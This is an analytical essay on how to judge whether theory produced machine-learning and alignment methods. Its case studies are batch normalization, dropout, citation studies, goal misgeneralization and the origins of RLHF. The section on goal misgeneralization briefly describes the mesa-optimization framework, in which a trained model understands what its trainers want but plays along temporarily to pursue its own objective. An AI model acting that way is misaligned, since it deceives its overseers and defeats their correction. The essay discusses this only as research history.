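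The theory also leaves a good deal unexplained. The team had theoretical grounds for copying settings across widths, but only experimental evidence for copying them across depths, batch sizes and training times. For copying across widths to be useful, the narrow network must be wide enough for its best settings to have stabilised, but still perform much worse than the wide one. Experiments show that such widths exist, but Yang and colleagues say it is unclear why.

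### Batch normalization

The theory behind batch normalization is much vaguer than the theory behind µP, and it is probably wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, started from the fact that each layer of a network learns from the outputs of the layers below it, which change as those layers train. They called the resulting change in the distribution of activations "internal covariate shift" and argued that keeping a layer's inputs stable should speed up training, because the layer would not constantly have to readjust.

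Their method takes a small batch of training examples and, for each activation x, subtracts the batch's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then rescales the result:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, y = γx̂ + β.

The network learns γ and β during training.

Internal covariate shift seems to have shaped where the normalization goes. Researchers had long known that networks train faster when their inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Ioffe and Szegedy extended this treatment to the inner layers, because each of them also faces changing inputs. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function to it. They normalized this sum rather than the layer's inputs, explaining that the inputs probably come out of another nonlinear function, so the shape of their distribution would keep changing even with a fixed mean and variance. They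 expected the weighted sum to be closer to a bell curve and therefore easier to stabilize. An engineer who only wanted to keep the numbers at a convenient size could have normalized either one.

Other choices had more ordinary sources. Removing correlations at every layer would have taken too much computation, so Ioffe and Szegedy normalized each activation separately. They used small batches because recomputing statistics over all the training data was impractical. When they computed the normalization outside the training step, the model diverged, so they made it part of the network. They added γ and β so that normalization would not limit what the network could represent. If anything, the aim of reducing covariate shift is a reason to leave these two out, since they allow the output's mean and variance to drift again.

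The results were impressive. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation three years later in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized one. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all.

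Because the mean and variance may be too crude a measure of the shift, the team also tried a broader definition based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts a layer's weights. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after the layers below had been updated. A large difference means that updating the lower layers changed how the layer itself should be adjusted. Batch normalization often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer linear network, there was almost no shift by this measure without normalization. With normalization, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, but the network trained far better.

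Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalization helps because it makes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes larger steps safe. They found that other kinds of normalization worked about as well without stabilising the distributions, so they suggested that batch normalization's benefits might be "somewhat serendipitous". *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, a 2018 paper, proposes that some of the benefit may come from separating the length of a weight vector from its direction. The correct explanation remained open, but the evidence had gone against the original one.

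Internal covariate shift is still part of batch normalisation's history, because the inventors gave it as their reason for normalising inside the network and for choosing where to do it. They may have simplified the story afterwards, and the choice of location is much less distinctive than AdaBoost's factor or µP's 1/d. But the simplest reading is that a mistaken theory led them to a method that worked.

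The case also weakens the argument that a theory gains support when it recommends an untried design that then works. Batch normalization had several effects at once. Ioffe and Szegedy noted that it made training less sensitive to the scale of the weights and allowed higher learning rates. Its success therefore could not show which effect was responsible. The noise experiment could, because it removed the stability and kept the other effects.

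### Dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. In the original version, each hidden unit has a 50% chance of being left out each time the network processes a training example. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reports that dropout cut an image classifier's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

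They explained dropout in several ways. It prevents what they called co-adaptation, because a unit that cannot depend on its neighbours has to learn something useful by itself. It also trains a different network on almost every example, with all the networks sharing weights, so the final network approximates an average over a huge number of models. They described this as an extreme form of bagging, an older technique that trains models on different random selections of the data and combines them. They also noted a similarity to an evolutionary theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work only in combination.

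It is hard to tell from the design which of these ideas came first, because leaving units out at random fits all of them. When training is finished, every unit is switched on and its outgoing weights are halved. In a network with one hidden layer and a standard output for classification, this gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all possible smaller networks. The halving seems specific to the theory of model averaging, but Hinton and colleagues also explain it more simply by pointing out that twice as many units are now active. As for the 50% rate, they had tried various rates and found that almost all of them helped, though extreme ones tended to do worse.

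The inventors also changed how they presented the evolutionary analogy. In 2012 they mentioned it in the last paragraph as an "intriguing similarity". In the longer journal paper that Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues published in 2014, it opens the section on motivation. Hinton may have had the analogy in mind all along, but someone who read only the 2014 paper would give evolutionary theory more credit than someone who read only the 2012 paper.

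More explanations followed. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) cites a proof that, in linear regression, dropout is equivalent to a familiar penalty on large weights. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) compares dropout to the firing of neurons in the brain and proposes a variant of the method. The best-known later account is by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who showed in 2016 that one can interpret training with dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, which weights each possible model by its probability given the data.

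The Bayesian interpretation of dropout probably did not generate the method. Hinton and colleagues had discussed Bayesian averaging in 2012, but as a more complicated alternative that weights models unequally, whereas dropout weights them equally. Bayesian theory does deserve credit for a new procedure that Gal and Ghahramani used their interpretation to justify. They left dropout switched on after training, ran the same input through the network many times, and treated the spread of the answers as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

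Many theories fit the same simple procedure, so a theory's good fit with a method is weak evidence that the method came from it. When a theorist elegantly explains an existing alignment method, a sceptic has good reason to ask how many other theories would have explained it too.

### Truth, usefulness and origin

Whether a theory is true, whether it is useful and whether it led to a particular method are separate questions. Internal covariate shift was probably the wrong explanation of batch normalization, but it was useful to the inventors and probably led to their design. The smoothing account has better evidence. It came too late to lead to batch normalization, but it could still help someone design a replacement. The mathematics of infinitely wide networks led to µP, but it does not fully explain why copying settings from a small network to a larger one is so useful.

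A theory can therefore deserve credit for a method even if the theory was wrong, and a method's success does not establish that the theory it came from is reliable. A funder could reasonably support a theory that is probably false, as Lakatos would have supported Prout's, if it leads people to do valuable work they would not otherwise do. But someone deciding whether to rely on a method's safety guarantee needs the theory behind that guarantee to be true.

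### What a name can do

A name can change what people do, although sceptics often say that theorists have "merely" named things. A year after Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) described internal covariate shift as an important problem that they had identified, and offered another way to remove it. The new method did not depend on batch statistics, which batch normalization cannot compute properly from a single example. The name had given other researchers a problem to work on, though probably the wrong one.

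A shared name also helps people compare results. Researchers who each describe a failure in their own words may measure different things without noticing. Once they use the same term, someone can ask for a definition and check whether the findings agree. This took a while for internal covariate shift, the term Ioffe and Szegedy used to explain batch normalization. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) still guesses at what they meant, although it considers the term no more worthy of criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims in machine learning. But because so many people repeated the explanation, Santurkar and colleagues had a specific claim they could test by measurement.

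Naming a failure such as goal misgeneralization can be a contribution if the name changes later research. A defender who credits theorists with the name should be able to point to people who began working on the failure because of it, or to experiments that became comparable because they shared its definition. If researchers were already studying the same failure under another description and carried on as before, the sceptic is right that it is only a name.

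## What citations can and cannot show

Citations are the obvious way to find people whom a theory influenced, because they are public, dated and countable by anyone. But the count depends on how far back one looks, what one counts and how much weight each item gets. Two American teams ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they traced modern technology back to the research behind it and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

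### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight in 1963 to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and two nuclear warheads. Most were improved versions of older systems. For each system, the team listed the technical advances that its predecessor had lacked, and traced each advance to the "events" that had made it possible. An event was a novel idea followed by an engineering application. The teams used archives, interviewed many of the people involved, and spent about 40 person-years on the work.

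Of the about 700 events found, 91% were classed as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all of the science was applied. Only two events (0.3%) came from basic research, which is done without a practical aim.

This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. It commissioned a rival study called TRACES, which the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published in 1968. The TRACES teams looked at civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope and magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memories. They classed about 70% of the events they found as "non-mission" research, meaning research done for the sake of knowledge, without special regard for its use. Their history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial product in the early 1950s.

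The best-known explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight looked back only 20 years. We can check this against TRACES, whose teams recorded when each event happened. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already taken place, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose TRACES had found 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented pattern. Then 21 of the non-mission events and about 19 of the others would fall within Hindsight's window, and the non-mission share would drop from 70% to about 53%. That is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%, so the window can't be the whole explanation.

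Much of the remaining difference came from what the teams counted. Hindsight did not count anything the older weapon already had, so the physics behind a 1940s radar was excluded when engineers improved that radar in the 1950s. It also did not count a discovery as an event unless the discovery had an engineering application of its own. TRACES studied new inventions and stopped counting when the product appeared, which left out the years of engineering that usually follow. Each TRACES team also classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's. The same demonstration of a new concept could be classified as technology in Hindsight and as non-mission research by a TRACES team.

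Both studies gave every event the same weight. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, criticised Hindsight for this. Its handful of scientific events included the creation of the transistor, which counted for as much as a better way of manufacturing a part. Hindsight's report conceded that events differ in value. But neither team estimated what the weapons would have been like without the transistor, which they would have needed to do to say how much more it was worth. They counted steps in the production of a technology, and a large number of steps doesn't show that the technology depended on any of them.

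The two results are compatible, because old basic research could be essential to a new kind of device and still contribute very little to the next version of it. Someone tracing an alignment method likewise has to choose between asking what made that kind of method possible and asking what contributed to the latest version. If the method is a small change to an existing training procedure, searching back three years will turn up mostly engineering, while searching back seventy will turn up information theory and the origins of game theory. Either search could be done honestly, but how far back it goes would largely determine the answer.

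### What a reference means

Hindsight and TRACES at least relied on experts to judge each link. Counting citations takes much less effort because it replaces the experts with the reference list. This works only if authors cite what influenced them and nothing else, but there is good evidence that they often omit influences and cite work that didn't influence them.

In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reported a survey that asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields how much they had been influenced by works they cited. The survey covered 17,154 references, sampled at random from the respondents' own papers. Respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. The researchers think part of the reason is that people read a paper more carefully if they expect it to be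 good, and they found experimentally that showing readers a low citation count made them think less of a paper. So a reference to a famous theory is probably better evidence of influence than a reference to an obscure one. The survey depends, however, on respondents' memories and their willingness to admit citing work they had barely used.

In a survey published in 2000, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty asked American inventors about earlier patents that their own patents cited. They also included a decoy, an uncited patent from the same technical area and period, without saying which one it was. Inventors reported more contact with the cited inventions than with the decoys, so the citations did carry information. But as many as half of the citations seemed to involve no communication between the inventors. One reason is that lawyers and patent examiners add references that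 the inventor may never have seen.

The decoy would be easy to adapt to alignment research. An interviewer could ask a method's inventors about a theory they cite and a similar theory from the same years that they don't cite. If the inventors describe both as helpful background, their praise for the first theory is weak evidence that it contributed to the method.

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts studied the opposite error, in which an author leaves out something that mattered. In the 1980s they read 15 papers on the history of genetics closely enough to work out which earlier studies each one relied on, then checked the reference lists. On average the lists covered about 30% of the influences, and the best covered 64%. In a 2010 study of biogeography, they again found that most of the influence went uncited, and that authors habitually left out some entire types of work they used heavily.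 Fifteen papers is a small sample, and another reader might have identified different influences, but that reader would have to disagree with them a great deal for coverage to rise from 30% to nearly complete.

### How far a citation should change one's mind

Suppose a paper introduces a method and cites a theory. To estimate the probability that the theory helped to produce the method, a historian needs to know both how often authors cite a theory when it influenced them and how often they cite it when it didn't.

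Suppose a historian thinks there is a 20% chance that a mathematical model of flattery helped to produce a particular training method. Suppose also that 90% of papers whose methods came from the model cite it, and that 45% of other papers on flattery cite it too, because it is famous and referees expect to see it.

Out of 1,000 such methods, 200 came from the model, and the papers for 180 of them cite it. The other 800 didn't come from the model, but the papers for 360 of them cite it. So only 180 of the 540 citing papers describe methods that came from the model, and finding a citation raises the historian's probability from 20% to 33%. Of the 460 papers without the citation, 20 describe methods that came from the model, so a missing citation lowers the probability to about 4%.

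In this example, a missing citation is much better evidence than a citation. A sceptic who finds few theorists in the reference lists of practical papers might therefore feel justified in firmly concluding that the methods don't owe their existence to prior theory.

A 90% citation rate is too high for much of alignment theory, which appeared in forum posts, comments and conversations that machine-learning papers often don't cite even when they have used them. Suppose the model of flattery was a forum post, and that only 30% of the 200 papers that drew on it cite it, along with 15% of the other 800. A citation is still twice as likely in papers that used the model, so it raises the probability that a paper did so from 20% to 33% (60 of 180 citing papers). But 140 of the 820 papers without a citation also used the model, so a missing citation lowers the probability only to about 17%. When papers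 habitually leave out a type of source, a missing citation is almost no evidence that they didn't use it.

A theory-specific feature, such as an unusual equation from the model, is much stronger evidence than a citation. But the two are not independent evidence, because people who copy an equation usually cite its source.

### A procedure for tracing a method

Since a citation by itself settles so little, the historian has to look at what surrounds it.

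The first step is to find the earliest version of the method, which may be a preprint, a workshop paper, a code repository or a forum post, and can be years older than the publication everyone cites. Comparing it with later versions shows which references and explanations the authors added after the work was done, some perhaps because a referee asked for them. The authors may also have given an old explanation more prominence, as the inventors of dropout did with their evolutionary analogy.

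The historian should note where the paper cites the theory. Authors may cite a dozen works in an introduction to convince readers that the problem matters. A citation there may mean that the theory set the problem, or only that the authors were being polite. A citation where the authors explain a design choice is better evidence that the theory helped generate the design. The wording matters too, since "following Smith, we divide by d" is a much stronger claim than "see also Smith".

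The next step is to look for inherited material such as equations, code, test environments or lists of conditions. Arbitrary details are the most useful. Two teams might independently decide to penalise flattery, but if they use the same odd constant or repeat the same mistake, probably one copied the other or both copied a common source.

It makes sense to look outside the papers only after examining the papers themselves. Forum discussions, acknowledgements, funding and people who worked on both the theory and the method can reveal influences that nobody cited. But they mostly show that an idea could have influenced the method, not that it did, because researchers who share an office also share many ideas they never use.

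At each step the historian should record whether the problem, a definition, an experimental design or the method itself was passed on. It also helps to run the same search for a rival source, as Jaffe and colleagues did with their decoys. If ordinary machine-learning research supplied just as much, the theory deserves less credit than a one-sided search would suggest.

### Goal misgeneralization

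Goal misgeneralization, one of David Manheim's two examples of what theorists had contributed, is a good case for trying this procedure. Two papers brought the failure to machine-learning researchers' attention, and both have reference lists one can check.

The theory in question is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. They considered what happens if training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on some objective of its own. They called this "mesa-optimization". The model's objective might agree with the one its designers trained it on during training but differ from it elsewhere, which they called pseudo-alignment. In the most worrying form, the model understands what its trainers want and goes along with it temporarily to serve its own objective.

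This is a conceptual framework with very little mathematics. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post calling for more rigorous work on the subject, describes the framework's definitions as only "semi-formal".

#### The first demonstration

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) is the earliest version of the first paper. The team trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the team moved it elsewhere, the agent still played skilfully but pursued the wrong thing, usually ignoring the coin and running to the right-hand end. This happened less often if the team placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels.

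Koch and colleagues call the 2019 framework an important inspiration in their introduction and their main inspiration in their discussion of related work. The second statement is unusually direct, and few authors would make it out of politeness. It shows that they took at least the problem from the framework.

The framework also supplied some of the paper's content. The section that defines the failure lists conditions that make a model more likely to learn a substitute for the intended goal, such as the substitute being simpler or giving more frequent rewards. It introduces the list with "Following Hubinger et al.", a credit that a historian who read only introductions would miss.

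Hubinger and his colleagues used a definition that required the model to be carrying out a search for an objective that it represented internally. Koch's team dropped this requirement. They adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", saying that an agent has an objective if describing it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. The distinction between an agent that loses its abilities in a new setting and one that keeps them but pursues something else came from two forum posts, both of which the team cited. Vladimir Mikulik, who was also an author of the 2019 framework, wrote the first in 2019. Hubinger wrote the second in 2020, and the team took the term "objective robustness" from it.

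An uncited comment may also have mattered here. In 2020 Hubinger proposed an experiment to demonstrate the failure, and assumed that the model would need to do some kind of internal search. Rohin Shah replied that it would not, and that one could infer the model's objective by taking the intentional stance towards it. Koch's team took that stance a year later, and thanked both Shah and Hubinger for guidance throughout the project. Dennett's book is well known, so they could have found it without Shah's help. But reference lists tend to omit this sort of influence, and only the acknowledgements suggest where to look for it.

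The experimental designs are easier to trace. Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes with a green arrow marking the end, then moving the arrow. Koch and colleagues say their first maze experiment implements an idea of his. Their agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the same corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Another of their environments rewards an agent for opening chests with keys. Matthew Barnett had suggested it on the same forum in 2019, also as a way to demonstrate this failure. The team trained an agent where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, then tested it where keys were plentiful, and it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. An even earlier post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, had recommended looking for cases where a model competently pursues a substitute goal in unfamiliar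 settings.

In this case, the theorists and their circle contributed the problem, much of the definition and at least two of the experimental designs. Ordinary machine learning contributed the CoinRun game and the other software, the training algorithm, and the practice of testing agents on unseen levels. A citation count would obscure these differences because it gives every reference equal weight. The 2019 framework would count the same as Joseph Kruskal's 1956 paper on spanning trees, which is cited because the software uses his algorithm to draw the mazes.

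According to the acknowledgements, AI Safety Camp, a programme that introduces newcomers to the field, brought the authors together and funded the project along with MIRI. It is therefore hard to believe that these particular people would have run these experiments in 2021 if the theoretical tradition had not existed.

#### What changed in the next version

A year later the paper appeared under a new title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The new version still cited the 2019 framework but added a formal account of goal-directed behaviour, taken from a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues. That account compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is a "device" that responds to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the first explanation predicts the path much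 better, the agent counts as goal-directed.

Someone who read only the 2022 version might conclude that the experiments grew out of this mathematics. The 2021 version rules that out, because it states that a formal definition was outside the project's scope. The researchers ran the main experiments first and found the mathematics afterwards.

#### The second paper

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, treats the failure more broadly. It cites the 2019 framework in its introduction as one of two recent works suggesting that a system may pursue the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. It cites the framework again in its list of contributions and its related work section, both times mainly to point out an assumption it drops. Its definition, like Koch's, does not require internal search.

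Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it can do the task well there with only a little extra tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such a model behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. If the model has lost the ability to do the intended task, they count this as an ordinary failure of capability.

Four of the paper's five main examples were new settings for the idea, and the fifth was only a possible case. In one, a large language model learned from ten worked dialogues to ask the user for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. None of these designs came from the 2019 framework, so the paper took mainly the problem from it, along with a definition that it changed substantially.

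The most interesting example for assigning credit came from outside Shah's team. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a 3D world, partly by watching a partner that knew the order. When that team swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost reward at every step. Ed Hughes, a member of that team, brought the case to Shah's attention. Hughes's team had already suggested training the agent with a wider variety of partners as a remedy.

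These engineers had found a case of the failure and proposed a fix in the course of ordinary work. Shah and colleagues also list older cases from image recognition. One program for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers already called this "spurious correlation". The new idea was that a system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal could do much more harm than one that just breaks. Koch's team thought practitioners may have known the failure was possible, but said nobody had discussed it much as a separate problem. Both papers therefore look like problem-setting theory, in which theorists picked out part of a known problem and gave people a reason to study it.

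The most immediate remedy in both papers is more varied training data. When the DeepMind team repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time. But varied training data was already a standard tool, so this remedy did not come from the theory.

#### The missing link to Goodhart's law

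Manheim's account of goal misgeneralization also involved Goodhart's law, but the citations give much less evidence of that link. The 2021 version of the first paper cites no work on the law, and none of the 57 references in Shah and colleagues is about it. The 2022 version of the first paper comes closest by citing Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), they tie Goodhart's law to AI's effect on humanity by formalising how an AI could do great damage if its goal leaves out some of what people care about. That problem comes from giving the system the wrong goal, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers gave it the right one. The 2022 version also cites *Embedded Agency* (2019), which has a section on the law, but in connection with a different topic.

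The theory and the experiments do resemble each other. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, from a paper by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In one, called "extremal", optimization pushes a system out of the range in which the measure and the real goal go together. In CoinRun, though, the change came from the experimenters moving the coin, not from harder optimization. One of the DeepMind team's environments is a better match. Its agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain. As the agent gets better at chopping, it destroys the forest and ends up in a situation it has not learned to handle. But many theories can fit a finished result, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the experiment came from.

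The best evidence for a connection is that Garrabrant, who wrote about Goodhart's law with Manheim in 2018, also co-wrote the 2019 framework with four others. The law could have influenced the framework through him, and the experiments through the framework, without being cited in either later paper, so this is where a missing citation should count least. But Garrabrant's involvement in both shows only that influence was possible, and Manheim, as his co-author, may have found the link more natural than an outsider would. On present evidence, Manheim was right that theorists anticipated goal misgeneralization, and his claim about Goodhart's law is plausible but unproven.

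#### From a failure to a method

None of this is yet a practical alignment method, but a later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), comes closer. It states the failure as a formal problem and compares two training objectives. The usual one is to maximise average reward. The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in a given environment.

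CoinRun shows why this might help. Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching the coin, and the coin is out of place in 1% of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the right, and never hits a misplaced coin by accident, averages 9.9. Training that only approximately maximises the average reward could easily stop there. But the agent's regret on the unusual levels is 10, however rare they are, so a procedure that minimises the worst regret would reject it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were also more resistant to the failure than standard training on randomly varied environments, although they did not always find the agent that the theory calls for.

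Before the work on goal misgeneralization, researchers had already developed methods that seek out training environments in which an agent has high regret. That work gave the methods a new use and a proof about when the underlying aim would succeed. Someone who counted citations in the 2025 paper could easily credit the 2019 framework with a training method that was already available.

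## Independent reinvention and the case of human-feedback training

Citations are evidence of how people arrived at a method, but poor evidence of whether anyone else would have arrived at it without the theory. The most direct evidence that someone would have is a case in which someone did. Sociologists of science have collected cases of repeated discovery for a century, mostly to argue that no individual discoverer is essential.

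### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, four astronomers reported sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each designed a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, an invention depends very little on any one person's talent.

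Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is normal and that single discoveries are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Merton suspected that many apparent singletons were multiples cut short. Scientists who see someone else publish their result usually drop the work, as the imaginary laboratory in Lyon did when Leeds published the flattery penalty first.

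A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person. To think about these missing cases, Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded pickers, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples (*Little Science, Big Science*, 1963). On average, 368 apples are chosen by nobody, 368 by one picker, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. The last three numbers are close to Merton's. But of the 632 apples that are chosen, 368, or 58%, have only one picker. Merton's figures are therefore compatible with most discoveries having a single discoverer.

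Michaël Bikard found a more systematic way to collect recent cases, described in *Idea Twins* (2020). When two papers report the same discovery at about the same time, later authors tend to cite them together in the same bracket. Bikard searched for such pairs and found several hundred simultaneous discoveries. In one study of how an idea's surroundings affect what happens to it, he looked at discoveries made by both a university team and a company team. Inventors' patents were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper. The discovery was the same in each pair, so its quality could not explain the difference.

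The ideal evidence on whether an alignment method depended on prior theory would be two teams reaching the same method, one starting from the theory and the other working without it. The second team's work would show roughly what people could do without the theory, and how soon.

### Sameness and independence

People who count multiple discoveries have to decide which discoveries are the same. Thomas Kuhn raised this problem in a 1959 essay on the discovery of energy conservation, which historians often credit to several people at once. He identified twelve men who grasped important parts of the idea between 1830 and 1850, but few of them said the same thing. Some wrote about steam engines and others about a single force behind all of nature. Their work looks like one discovery mainly to people who already know the finished theory.

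A method will have more discoverers if it is described more broadly. Many people have thought of training a machine with human approval, but only one team published the exact algorithm that alignment researchers usually cite. To show that theory was unnecessary, a sceptic must therefore find a reinvention that would have done the same job.

The discoverers may also share a source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had given them a crucial idea. Their double discovery is good evidence that natural selection could have been discovered without either man, but it is no evidence that Malthus was dispensable. Similarly, two laboratories that have no contact with each other might develop the same method after reading the same theorist. A reinvention shows that a theory was dispensable only if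 the reinventors were independent of both the theory and the people who held it.

### Estimating the wait

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose n groups work independently, and each has the same constant rate λ of finding a method. A group with a rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. The probability that one group has found nothing by time t is exp(−λt), so the probability that all n have found nothing is exp(−nλt). The probability that at least one has succeeded is therefore

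1 − exp(−nλt),

and the average wait for the first success is 1/(nλ).

If three groups each had a success rate of 0.2 a year, a made-up figure, the average wait for the first success would be 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. The chance of at least one success within two years would be 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70%.

If all three groups are working from the same essay, so closely that they will succeed or fail together, they amount to one independent chance. The average wait is then five years, and the chance of success within two years is 33%. A historian who found three laboratories working on the method would have thought it much closer to inevitable than it was.

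We can also use the model to estimate how much one group speeds things up. Without one of the three independent groups, the average wait would have been 30 months instead of 20, so the group shortened the average wait by ten months. If we already know that this group succeeded first, the other two would have needed another 30 months on average from that day, because with constant rates their past work doesn't bring them any closer to success. The two figures are consistent because the group has a one-in-three chance of being first, and a third of 30 is ten. A funder deciding in advance should use ten months, and a historian giving credit afterwards should use 30.

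In reality, groups make progress, and their rates change. An idea may be out of reach for decades until somebody develops something it requires, such as faster computers, and then several groups will find it within a year or two.

### The 2017 algorithm

Alignment researchers usually cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which appeared in June 2017, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the usual score. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, and several of his co-authors were at DeepMind.

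Training repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. A reward model supplies the reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person watches both and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
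3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, so that it predicts them more accurately.

To turn choices into rewards, the team used a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The probability is 73% if the totals are 3 and 2, and 50% if they are equal. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match people's choices. Since people sometimes press the wrong button, the team assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and limits every prediction to at most 95%.

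An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, but people judged less than 1% of its interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues used several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Asking for judgements throughout training was important. When the team collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

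With 700 human comparisons, the method performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robots. Results on Atari were more mixed, and on one game the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. But the team used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a good scoring formula.

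### Where the parts came from

Very little in the algorithm was new in 2017. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952 to analyse experiments in which people compare things in pairs. The model is a multiple discovery, since the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929 for ranking chess players. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings that chess players use today.

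The idea of training an agent with a learned model of a person's judgements was at least nine years old. In their 2008 paper *TAMER*, Knox and Stone had a person watch a program play Tetris and give each move a positive or negative score. The program learned to predict the scores and chose the moves with the highest predictions. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it had learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a trainer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first systems to resemble modern RLHF.

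TAMER had a practical purpose. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains that trial and error becomes expensive when agents start driving cars or investing money, and that a human trainer can reduce the number of trials. TAMER also let people without technical training teach an agent a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

The 2017 algorithm used comparisons, which came from preference-based reinforcement learning, instead of the scores used in TAMER. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), modern RLHF originates in that earlier work, and two groups introduced the approach independently in 2011. The groups, one near Paris and the other in Marburg and Darmstadt, published at the same conference. Eyke Hüllermeier, who belonged to the German group, also co-wrote the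 survey, so the claim of independence comes partly from a member of one of the groups.

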